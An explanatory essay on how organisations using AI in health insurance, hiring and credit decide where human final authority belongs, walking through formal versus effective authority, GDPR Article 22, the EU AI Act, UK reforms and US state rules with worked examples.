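# Where human final decision authority belongs in AI-assisted high-judgment and regulated work

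## Final authority and the steps of a decision

Final decision authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect unless someone appeals or reopens it. A bank's credit officer has this authority over a loan application, and a hiring manager over a job offer. Organisations in medicine, insurance, hiring, credit, law and compliance now use AI systems to read files, draft documents and propose outcomes, so they have to work out which parts of a decision a person must still make and how to tell whether that person is really making them.

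The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states, and 84 percent reported using AI or machine learning. Among companies selling individual major medical cover, 68 percent were using AI or exploring its use for approving treatment in advance, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A good part of that 68 percent were probably only exploring it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) puts reported use for advance approval at 37 percent and notes that there is still little concrete evidence of how well the tools work.

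Some of this work is high-judgment, meaning that competent people can read the same file and disagree, and their reasons matter as well as their answer. Deciding whether a patient's back pain justifies surgery is an example. Some of the work is regulated, meaning that law fixes who may decide, or how. The two overlap a great deal, but either can occur alone. A charity choosing between research proposals exercises plenty of judgment, but hardly any law governs who chooses. Conversely, law can impose requirements that take little judgment to check. Since January 2026, most public-sector health plans in the US have had to decide certain urgent requests within 72 hours and non-urgent ones within seven calendar days, according to Undark (2026).

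Refusing to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary is both a high-judgment and a regulated decision. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may issue such a refusal, and an automated process may not do so alone, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a study by the health policy research organisation KFF. KFF also found that almost all state laws of this type concern medical necessity and do not necessarily cover administrative questions, such as whether a plan excludes the treatment altogether. Yet interpreting an exclusion clause can take as much judgment as interpreting a scan. An organisation that assumes the regulated decisions are the difficult ones will therefore assign some of its reviewers to the wrong decisions.

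### Four functions of automation

Whether to automate "the decision" is usually too coarse a question. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four functions that a designer can automate separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, regardless of the level chosen for the others.

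The level of automation can differ between steps of the same decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool for finding bleeding in the brain. The software analyses a CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor then interprets the images and decides whether to intervene. The hospital has automated much of the analysis and left the selection with a person.

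Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A doctor who used to search a scan for bleeding and now checks regions that software has marked is doing a different job, and she may be better or worse at it.

### A request to a health insurer in seven steps

In prior authorization, an insurer checks whether a patient's health plan covers care before the patient receives it. Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to pay for a spinal fusion, and the plan covers the operation only if six months of physiotherapy have failed. The request passes through seven decision steps, each a part of the decision that a different person or system could handle.

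| Decision step | Function | What AI can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the file | Acquiring information | A sorted file, an urgency flag, a list of missing documents |
| Extracting facts | Acquiring information, with some analysis | A summary of diagnosis, earlier treatment and test results |
| Comparing facts with coverage criteria | Analysing information | A checklist marking each criterion as met, unmet or undocumented |
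| Proposing an outcome | Selecting a decision | A recommendation to approve, refuse or ask for more evidence, with reasons |
| Deciding | Selecting a decision | An approval or refusal that takes effect, if the insurer lets the system issue one |
| Notifying | Carrying out the decision | A letter with reasons and appeal rights, and an instruction to the payment system |
| Hearing an appeal | All four again | A digest of new evidence, a comparison with the first decision, a draft ruling |

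Doctors and hospitals also use AI, to gather clinical records and fill in the insurer's forms, and patients can use it to draft an appeal. KFF describes "ambient scribes", tools that turn a consultation into a written summary and automatically place it in the patient's electronic record. So the file may contain AI-written text before the insurer receives it, and an insurer's system that extracts facts from the file may be working from another system's summary.

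Automating the deciding step doesn't require new technology either. Insurers have used decision trees to generate approvals for years. KFF also describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing medical need individually. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement that set up a fund for the patients.

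Proposing and deciding share a function in the table, and the screen may show the same words, "refuse, physiotherapy criterion unmet", at both steps. The insurer's own rule about when those words take effect distinguishes the two steps. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that receive the same machine recommendations. In one, staff can question a recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In the other, the recommendation becomes a default assignment, and employees must justify any departure from it. The second workplace has given the same software much more authority.

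### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the authority the rules assign, while effective authority belongs to whoever's judgment determines the outcome. The distinction comes from economics, where effective authority is called "real" authority. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled a boss who has the right to decide and a subordinate who investigates the options and suggests one. The boss can always overrule the subordinate, but she won't if she knows much less than he does and their aims are close enough, because choosing blindly would risk a worse result.

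In the model, *E* is the probability that the boss informs herself fully about the options, and *e* is the probability that the subordinate does. An informed boss picks whatever she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, his proposal goes through. Suppose the boss is a physician reviewer who works through the underlying records in one case out of five, and the subordinate is an AI system that always has a proposal ready. Then *E* is 0.2, *e* is 1, and the system's proposal settles four cases out of five, although the physician signs all five.

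The analogy is imperfect in a worrying way. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend inaction. An AI system can produce a fluent recommendation from a file it has misread, so the recommendation is no sign that the system is well informed. The model's subordinate also has private interests, such as career prospects, that pull his suggestions away from what the boss would want. The company that configures an AI system likewise has a financial interest in what it recommends. Mello and colleagues report a worry that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs or reduce approvals.

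Overload and urgency both move effective authority downwards, according to Aghion and Tirole. A boss with too many matters to oversee has little time to learn about each, and ends up endorsing proposals she would otherwise have rejected. They mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only became involved once they received it. A physician who first sees a case when she receives the proposed refusal is in much the same position.

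In the spinal fusion example, suppose the patient completed the physiotherapy at another clinic, and the only record is a scanned letter deep in the file. The extraction misses the letter, the comparison marks the criterion as unmet, and the system proposes refusal. The physician receives a consistent two-page summary, reads it carefully, and refuses. She held the formal authority throughout, but the error at the second of the seven steps had already determined the outcome, and reading the summary more carefully would not have revealed it.

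Mello and colleagues also worry that a summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer, even when the full file is available. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary and recommendation, and they accept that this saves less time. People have always prepared files for other people, and a tired physician skimming a hundred pages loses facts as well, so effective authority was shifting away from named deciders long before AI. But a clerk's oversight affects the files that clerk handles, while a system that cannot read scanned letters will miss them in every file the insurer receives.

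A ranking can do the same thing less visibly. If software orders 400 job applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, she has formally decided about all 400, but the ranking determined the outcome for the other 380. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, traces the problem to an earlier step, the choice of what the system measures, such as predicted cost in place of need or a score in place of merit. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often have lower costs because they have less access to care. A reviewer could not have found this error by checking each score against the cost data.

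In all these cases, the decider lacks something she needs in order to disagree. But even a reviewer who has the file, the competence and the power to refuse can let the machine's output determine the outcome. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against the evidence at hand.

None of this follows from how good or cheap the AI is. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which compares the cost of human and AI workers at each position in a hierarchy, explicitly leaves open whether the AI holds formal authority or a manager keeps final responsibility. Even if an insurer learned that software compares files with criteria more accurately than its nurses do, it would still have to choose who may refuse a patient.

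### Where the human stands

The usual phrase for keeping a person involved, "human in the loop", conveys very little. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that it makes systems sound safe without describing what the person does. They suggest more useful questions, such as whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for someone to tell it to act. A person can occupy one of three positions: stopping the machine, telling it to act, or becoming involved only after the outcome has taken effect.

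With approval before effect, no decision takes effect until a person agrees to it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, uses this approach for refusals in WISeR, a pilot in which AI companies help to review requests for certain services. The pilot began in six states in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS requires a licensed medical reviewer to examine every refusal, so a refusal is delayed if the reviewer is ill or has a backlog.

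When a person monitors a system and can stop it, outcomes take effect unless that person intervenes. An insurer might let its system send out approvals all day while a supervisor watches and can halt it. Engineers often call this "human on the loop". On the scale of automation levels in Parasuraman and colleagues, it is one step above requiring approval: at level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. At level six the supervisor's silence counts as approval rather than refusal, so every outcome goes through if she is absent. She also needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it, which Gaube and colleagues treat as the conditions for any intervention. Without both, the organisation makes her responsible for harm she cannot prevent.

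In review afterwards, a person examines an outcome that has already taken effect. An insurer might audit last month's approvals, or compare refusal rates between groups of patients. This can reveal patterns that nobody could see in a single file, such as a system becoming less accurate since its launch. Gaube and colleagues count such work on aggregate data as a separate layer of oversight. Review afterwards prevents future errors better than it repairs past ones, since an insurer can pay for an operation late but cannot undo the months that the patient waited.

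An insurer can use all three positions at once. Its staff could approve refusals before they take effect, have the power to stop routine approvals, and audit both.

An appeal is also a review after the decision, but the affected person has to start it. MedCity News (2026) reports a KFF analysis of 2025 data, which found that patients and doctors rarely appeal when an insurer refuses prior authorization. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers, in which patients who appealed refusals from 2025 won roughly half the time. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include documents that the first reviewer never had. Even so, an insurer cannot treat a low number of appeals as a sign that its refusals are sound.

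## Finding where the law requires a human to decide

Laws on automated decisions impose three different duties, which organisations often confuse. Under the first, a person must make the decision. In Illinois, for example, only a clinical peer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Under the second, a person must supervise the system and be able to override the outcome it proposes, but need not look at every case. Under the third, the machine's decision takes effect, but a person must be available to reconsider it if anyone unhappy with it asks.

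Misreading the law can do harm by leading to too little human review or too much. An insurer may believe that a supervisor who can stop the system is enough when the law requires a doctor to decide every refusal. A lender that only has to give customers access to a human reviewer may instead pay staff to click through thousands of applications, which slows lending without protecting anyone.

The duty to have a human decide depends on which country's or state's law applies, what the organisation is deciding and, often, whether the answer is yes or no. An organisation has to check every step that could settle someone's outcome, including early ones such as ranking. General laws cover automated decisions or AI systems across many sectors, while sector laws reserve particular decisions for particular professions. The organisation has to check both, because complying with one is no defence under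 the other.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing them credit or rejecting their job application. A decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the competence, information and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect.

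Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So a bank can either involve a person in each decision, in which case Article 22 no longer applies, or rely on one of these exceptions and keep a person available on request. It must have a human decide if no exception applies.

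Token human review doesn't satisfy a legal requirement that a human decide. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

It can be harder to tell which step is the decision. In the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), also from 2023, a lender had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering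 into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had counted as the decision-maker, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the score was calculated. In effect, the Court placed the legal duty on whoever had real authority over the decision. A company that sells scores on job applicants or tenants may therefore be making decisions itself, even if its contracts call the product advice.

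The Court gave no threshold for "strongly", which leaves a wide range of unclear cases between a score that settles nearly every application and one that a loan officer weighs against payslips and an interview. A lender can at least count how often its staff lend to people with low scores. If they almost never do, the lender will struggle to argue that the score is only one factor among several.

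### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 has not changed yet, but it may. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "data omnibus", a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier, and several member states also objected. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, circulated a compromise in April 2026 that kept the ban with limited exceptions.

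Data protection authorities currently interpret the contract exception narrowly, so an organisation that could reasonably use a less intrusive method, such as human review, will struggle to call automation "necessary". Under a May compromise draft from the Council of the EU (2026), a human's ability to take the decision would no longer prevent an organisation from automating it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the organisation would have to use the less intrusive one. The ban would remain, but many more credit decisions, and perhaps hiring decisions, could qualify for the exception.

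Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament is expected to settle its own in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the final negotiations cannot begin before then (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). An organisation designing a process now should design it for Article 22 as it stands.

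### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act works more like product-safety law. The organisation that develops an AI system (the provider) must build it to certain standards, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) must operate it properly. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. A tool that scores CVs therefore still counts as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

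Article 14 concerns what the human overseer must be able to do. The provider has to design a high-risk system so that the overseer can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

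Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank that gives the job to a junior analyst who cannot reverse a refusal has breached Article 26, however good the software's controls are.

These duties require that a human be able to intervene. A bank could let a high-risk system refuse loans under a trained overseer and comply with Article 14, while Article 22 of the GDPR still prohibited every refusal. Organisations that treat "human oversight" as a single requirement are likely to miss this.

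Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The requirement covers only matches, so nobody has to check whether the system missed one.

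Overseers also need information that the deployer may not have. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to turn the Act's technical requirements into questions for people building recruitment systems. They examined systems built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The provider of the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical details it needs. The deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully.

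The typical recruitment system they describe also has the problem from SCHUFA. Human resources staff take the "final decision", but they choose from a shortlist that software has scored and ranked, so the score may itself be the decision for anyone left off the list.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 to Annex III systems, which include those used in hiring, credit and insurance. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late standards, guidance and national authorities. The GDPR applies in the meantime, so the sixteen-month postponement does not permit employers to reject applicants automatically.

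### The UK's move to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten this part of it. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

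Article 22A defines the decisions covered, 22B restricts some of them, 22C sets out the safeguards, and 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement. An organisation may now leave most significant decisions entirely to a machine, but it must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

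The stricter rules still apply to "special category" data, which includes health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), an organisation may base a solely automated decision even partly on such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides the reason for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Medical decisions and many insurance decisions rely on health data, so the reform relaxed the rules much less for hospitals and health insurers than for lenders.

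Under the ICO's test, the articles apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved. A system that only applies a rule a person has already set is not making the decision. When a machine rejects a payment card, for example, the shop made the decision by choosing which cards to accept. But if a lettings platform uses a system to judge how risky someone is from their rental history and behaviour, the system is deciding. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), using AI to summarise a meeting is usually outside the rules, but sorting hospital patients by predicted urgency, or setting a driver's premium from the tone of their social media posts, is within them if nobody meaningfully reviews the result.

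For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

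The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since that happens before any particular case arises, and neither does entering the data. The involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the ICO wants a record of it. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. If a human resources manager reviews the attendance data and then chooses to issue a warning, a person has made the decision.

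All of this comes from draft guidance. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO consultation page, 2026), and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The details could change, and a court could disagree with the regulator. The central idea is unlikely to be dropped, though, because Article 22A itself now contains the phrase "meaningful human involvement".

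### What the ICO found among employers

According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO also spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 to see how they were applying the idea. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. But most told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand.

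The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on the study, explains why this was often wrong. In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. She is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards these rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. The same process can therefore involve human decisions to advance some candidates and automated decisions to reject others.

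The ICO inferred likely practice from what thirty employers told and showed it, so its findings don't establish how common this is. But it could easily happen, because managers with too many applications read only the promising ones. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely.

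Employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option is legal in the UK and may be more honest than having a person approve decisions as a formality. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects employers using automated decisions to test for bias regularly, with monthly reviews, and to tell jobseekers how to challenge a decision.

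### State rules on automated decisions in the US

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal credit law, for example, entitles a rejected borrower to specific reasons but not to a human decision. The general rules on automated decisions come from state law.

California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules apply when the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

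California's test of human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The ICO's list is similar, and a manager who glances at red candidates would probably fail both tests.

A Californian business that uses automated decision-making technology without human involvement must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and usually let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. Employers also need not offer an opt-out from a hiring tool that they use solely to assess people's ability to do the job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant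 rejected through such a tool may therefore have no right under these rules to human involvement at any stage.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It gave people who receive an adverse "consequential" decision, in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and healthcare, a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. It required human review only when someone appeals, and only where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Because the law is unsettled, an organisation should check the current text and start date before relying on this summary of the 2024 version.

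### Who may refuse medical care

American health insurance law comes closest to plainly requiring a human to decide, though generally only for denials. Private insurers offer Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage. Under federal rules, before such a plan refuses all or part of a request as not medically necessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional with relevant expertise must review it. If the patient asks for reconsideration, a physician who was not involved in the first decision must make the new one.

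CMS told Medicare Advantage plans in 2024 that they may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions but must still consider the individual patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A plan may not end a patient's nursing facility coverage on day fourteen solely because an algorithm predicts, from a large dataset, that similar patients usually leave after two weeks.

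How an insurer may use AI in refusing care depends on state law. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review such a refusal individually, to use independent medical judgment, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas prohibits an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly". California might allow AI to propose a refusal with reasons for a doctor to adopt, but the Texas wording leaves some doubt about whether Texas would. A cautious insurer in Texas would let the software organise the file and have a person propose any refusal.

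State insurance rules generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, and federal law overrides most of those rules for Medicare Advantage. A national insurer may need to send two identical requests for a spinal fusion to different reviewers because the patients have different kinds of plan.

The focus on refusals is sensible because patients rarely need protection from an approval, and it lets insurers automate approvals. Data protection law covers approvals too. The ICO's examples of decisions with legal effects include approving a benefit or licence as well as refusing one. A British agency that automated its approvals and sent every refusal to a person would still owe safeguards to the people it approved.

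### Applying the tests to a CV screen

Suppose the recruiter with 400 applicants and time to read 20 applications uses software that scores every CV against the job description, sends her the top 20, and emails a rejection to the other 380 two days later. She interviews six people and hires one. She has clearly made the decision about the 20, which leaves the question of what the law requires for the 380 the software rejected.

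Each rejection is a decision about a person, because the software evaluated a career rather than applying a fixed rule. It is significant because it ends someone's chance of a job, and solely automated because nobody looked at it. The recruiter's ability to open any of the 380 files doesn't change this, because under the ICO's criteria she had to assess each one, and under California's she had to analyse it.

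| Law | Position of the 380 rejections | Human duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | A person must decide each one, if no exception applies |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Output of a high-risk system | A trained person with authority must be able to intervene |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Permitted with safeguards, with tighter limits on special category data | A person must be available on request |
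| California, from 1 January 2027 | Permitted with notice and an explanation on request | Possibly none, if the hiring exemption applies |

The EU employer has the most difficult position. Consent is a weak basis, because someone who wants a job is hardly free to refuse. The contract exception is more promising but probably doesn't apply here. In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities accept that an employer may need an automated first sift when a popular job attracts tens of thousands of applications. This employer has 400, and reading the other 380 at four minutes each would take about 25 hours, which is tedious but clearly possible. If the Council's May wording becomes law, the employer will have a better argument.

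If the employer buys the scores from a supplier, SCHUFA raises the possibility that the supplier is also making automated decisions, because the employer follows the scores in all 380 cases. The employer should find out whether the supplier has considered this before signing the contract.

In the UK the process can continue once the employer adds the safeguards, but CVs may mention a period of illness, a post in a trade union or voluntary work for a church. If the software uses any of that in its score, the decision rests partly on special category data, and the tighter limits apply. Removing such details before scoring is safer than assuming the model won't use them.

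Adding a "reject all" button would still leave the rejections solely automated, because the recruiter would be approving a list she hadn't read. Reading a random 40 of the 380 would be a useful check on the software, but the other 340 rejections would still be solely automated. UK and Californian rules would treat the decisions as hers if she read all 380, either with the scores hidden or with real freedom to ignore them.

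An employer might first use a fixed rule to reduce the number of applications. If the job legally requires a nursing licence, software can reject applicants who tick "no licence", and on the ICO's reasoning the employer made that decision when it set the rule. But if the software infers from a CV whether someone's experience abroad is equivalent to a licence, it is evaluating the applicant, and a person has to read that application.

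## Choosing which steps AI may draft, analyse or complete

Laws that require a human decision usually cover only one or two of its steps. In Illinois, for example, the clinical peer has to make the refusal, but the insurer may choose who or what sorts the file, extracts the facts and compares them with the coverage criteria. For each of these steps, the insurer can let AI complete the work without anyone checking its output, have AI draft or analyse and a person check the result before anyone relies on it, or have a person do the work without AI.

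### Five questions about each step

To choose between these options, an organisation can ask five questions about every step that the law leaves open:

- Can it reverse an error?
- Who bears the error?
- Can a reviewer check the output more cheaply than she could redo the work?
- Does the step weigh values, or only apply a rule?
- Does the organisation owe the affected person reasons from someone answerable for the result?

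A person should make the decision at any step that weighs values or where the organisation owes someone reasons for the result, however accurate the software is. AI can still prepare the material. AI can complete other steps if the organisation can easily reverse errors and would bear most of the harm from them. Otherwise, AI should only draft, and a person should check the draft. If checking takes as long as starting from scratch, a person may as well do the step without a draft.

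An error can be reversed only if somebody notices it in time. If software sends a spinal fusion request to the wrong team, that team will pass it on and the patient loses a day. If the software misses the letter showing that she completed her physiotherapy, the error looks just as reversible on a flowchart and would be as easy to correct, but nobody knows it happened.

Organisations look harder for errors that cost them money. An insurer loses money when it wrongly pays for an operation, but the patient bears the harm of a wrongful refusal. The incentive to overlook wrongful refusals is stronger in Medicare's WISeR pilot, because CMS pays the AI companies a share of the spending they prevent. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But if Medicare patients in the pilot appeal as rarely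 as privately insured patients do, most wrongful refusals will still earn the company money.

How hard an output is to check depends on what it asserts. If an AI summary states that physiotherapy began in March and gives a page number, a nurse can confirm it in seconds. If it states that the file contains no record of physiotherapy, she has to read the whole file, which is the work the software was meant to save her. Some outputs are impossible to check. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a tool that detects tumours from correlations between pixels that no doctor can see, so a doctor cannot verify its findings by eye.

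Values can be hard to spot in something that looks like a rule. Software can check whether a patient has had six months of physiotherapy, but whether the physiotherapy "failed" may be a judgment if the patient has less pain and still can't work. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid when there isn't enough for everyone. It scores them on seven criteria from theories of distributive justice, and Nowak accepts that dividing the decision into these seven criteria is itself a moral choice. People set the weights and the software applies them. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population, so the paper shows a way to divide the work but doesn't establish how well that division performs.

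An organisation can also turn a judgment into a rule without meaning to, for example by measuring cost instead of need. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that relying too heavily on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. Before a step is classed as rule-based, someone should check that the rule predates the software.

The duty to give reasons is clearest when a request is refused, since an approval rarely needs to be explained or reconsidered. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover her surgery will want to know why, and may reply that the reason is wrong. She needs someone who can consider her reply and change the decision.

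### Why a person should have the final say

People defend human final decision authority for four reasons: accuracy, accountability, legitimacy and the right to contest decisions. Organisations tend to treat these as a single reason, and then find that their argument for human review no longer holds when the software improves.

The argument from accuracy is that a person will catch some of the software's errors. Its strength depends on how many errors the software makes and how many the person catches, so, unlike the other three arguments, it weakens as AI gets better.

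Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the outcome. Software can't lose a medical licence, even if it makes half as many errors as a doctor. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), due to take effect in January 2027, declares that clinicians who are accountable and capable of "ethical reasoning" should make decisions about access to care, particularly refusals. But a named person may simply take the blame. Htin describes social workers using predictive software who can be accused of ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, or of enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

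Legitimacy concerns whether the people affected by a decision can accept it as valid. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) distinguishes this from safety. Fewer errors would not help if a benefits office classified every claimant correctly under a rule none of them could challenge, or if a hospital recommended statistically sound treatment without the patient understanding the trade-off.

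*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates two grounds on which individuals can use their right to contest a decision. The decision may misjudge what the available information supports, as when a lender gives a poor risk score to someone with a good record. Or it may be false about the person, as when a school punishes a student for cheating when she didn't. Better AI should reduce the first kind of mistake. But even a system that draws the best possible conclusion from its data will be wrong about some people, because the data don't include everything about them. For this reason, *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that a decision-maker must first rule out that someone is an exception, and look harder when the potential harm is greater.

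A right to contest decisions needs procedures to support it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists plain notice of how to object, an impartial review, short published deadlines, reasons and an actual remedy. It also recommends that silence not count as refusal. As AI improves, fewer people will have grounds to use these procedures, but those with a good case will need them as much as before.

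These reasons don't all require a person at the same step. For accuracy, it is better for a person to review the outcome before it takes effect. A named manager who can suspend the system can provide some accountability without seeing every file. Legitimacy may require people to choose the criteria openly, and the right to contest requires a person to hear the appeal. An insurer that has a doctor decide claims but automates appeals protects accuracy but weakens the right to contest.

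### The case for the more accurate decider

A less accurate human decider also harms people, who may never learn that software would have served them better. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to relying on human judgment, and it found far fewer defective pipes.

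Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision by government: overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of reasoning about individuals, and effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies such a right, and that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court and which would include due process, privacy and equality.

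Coglianese and Lai argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that public officials should compare AI with the fallible human process it would replace, not with perfection. In Togo, for example, a system that used mobile phone data to rank households for aid missed 53 percent of the eligible ones, but Nowak reports that the government's alternative, choosing by area, would have missed 55 to 67 percent. A detailed household survey would have missed only about 37 percent, but it needed a national register that Togo didn't have.

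Appeals to human reviewers can add errors too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who object to low grades their children deserved. If the reviewers give in to enough of these parents, the total number of wrong grades goes up.

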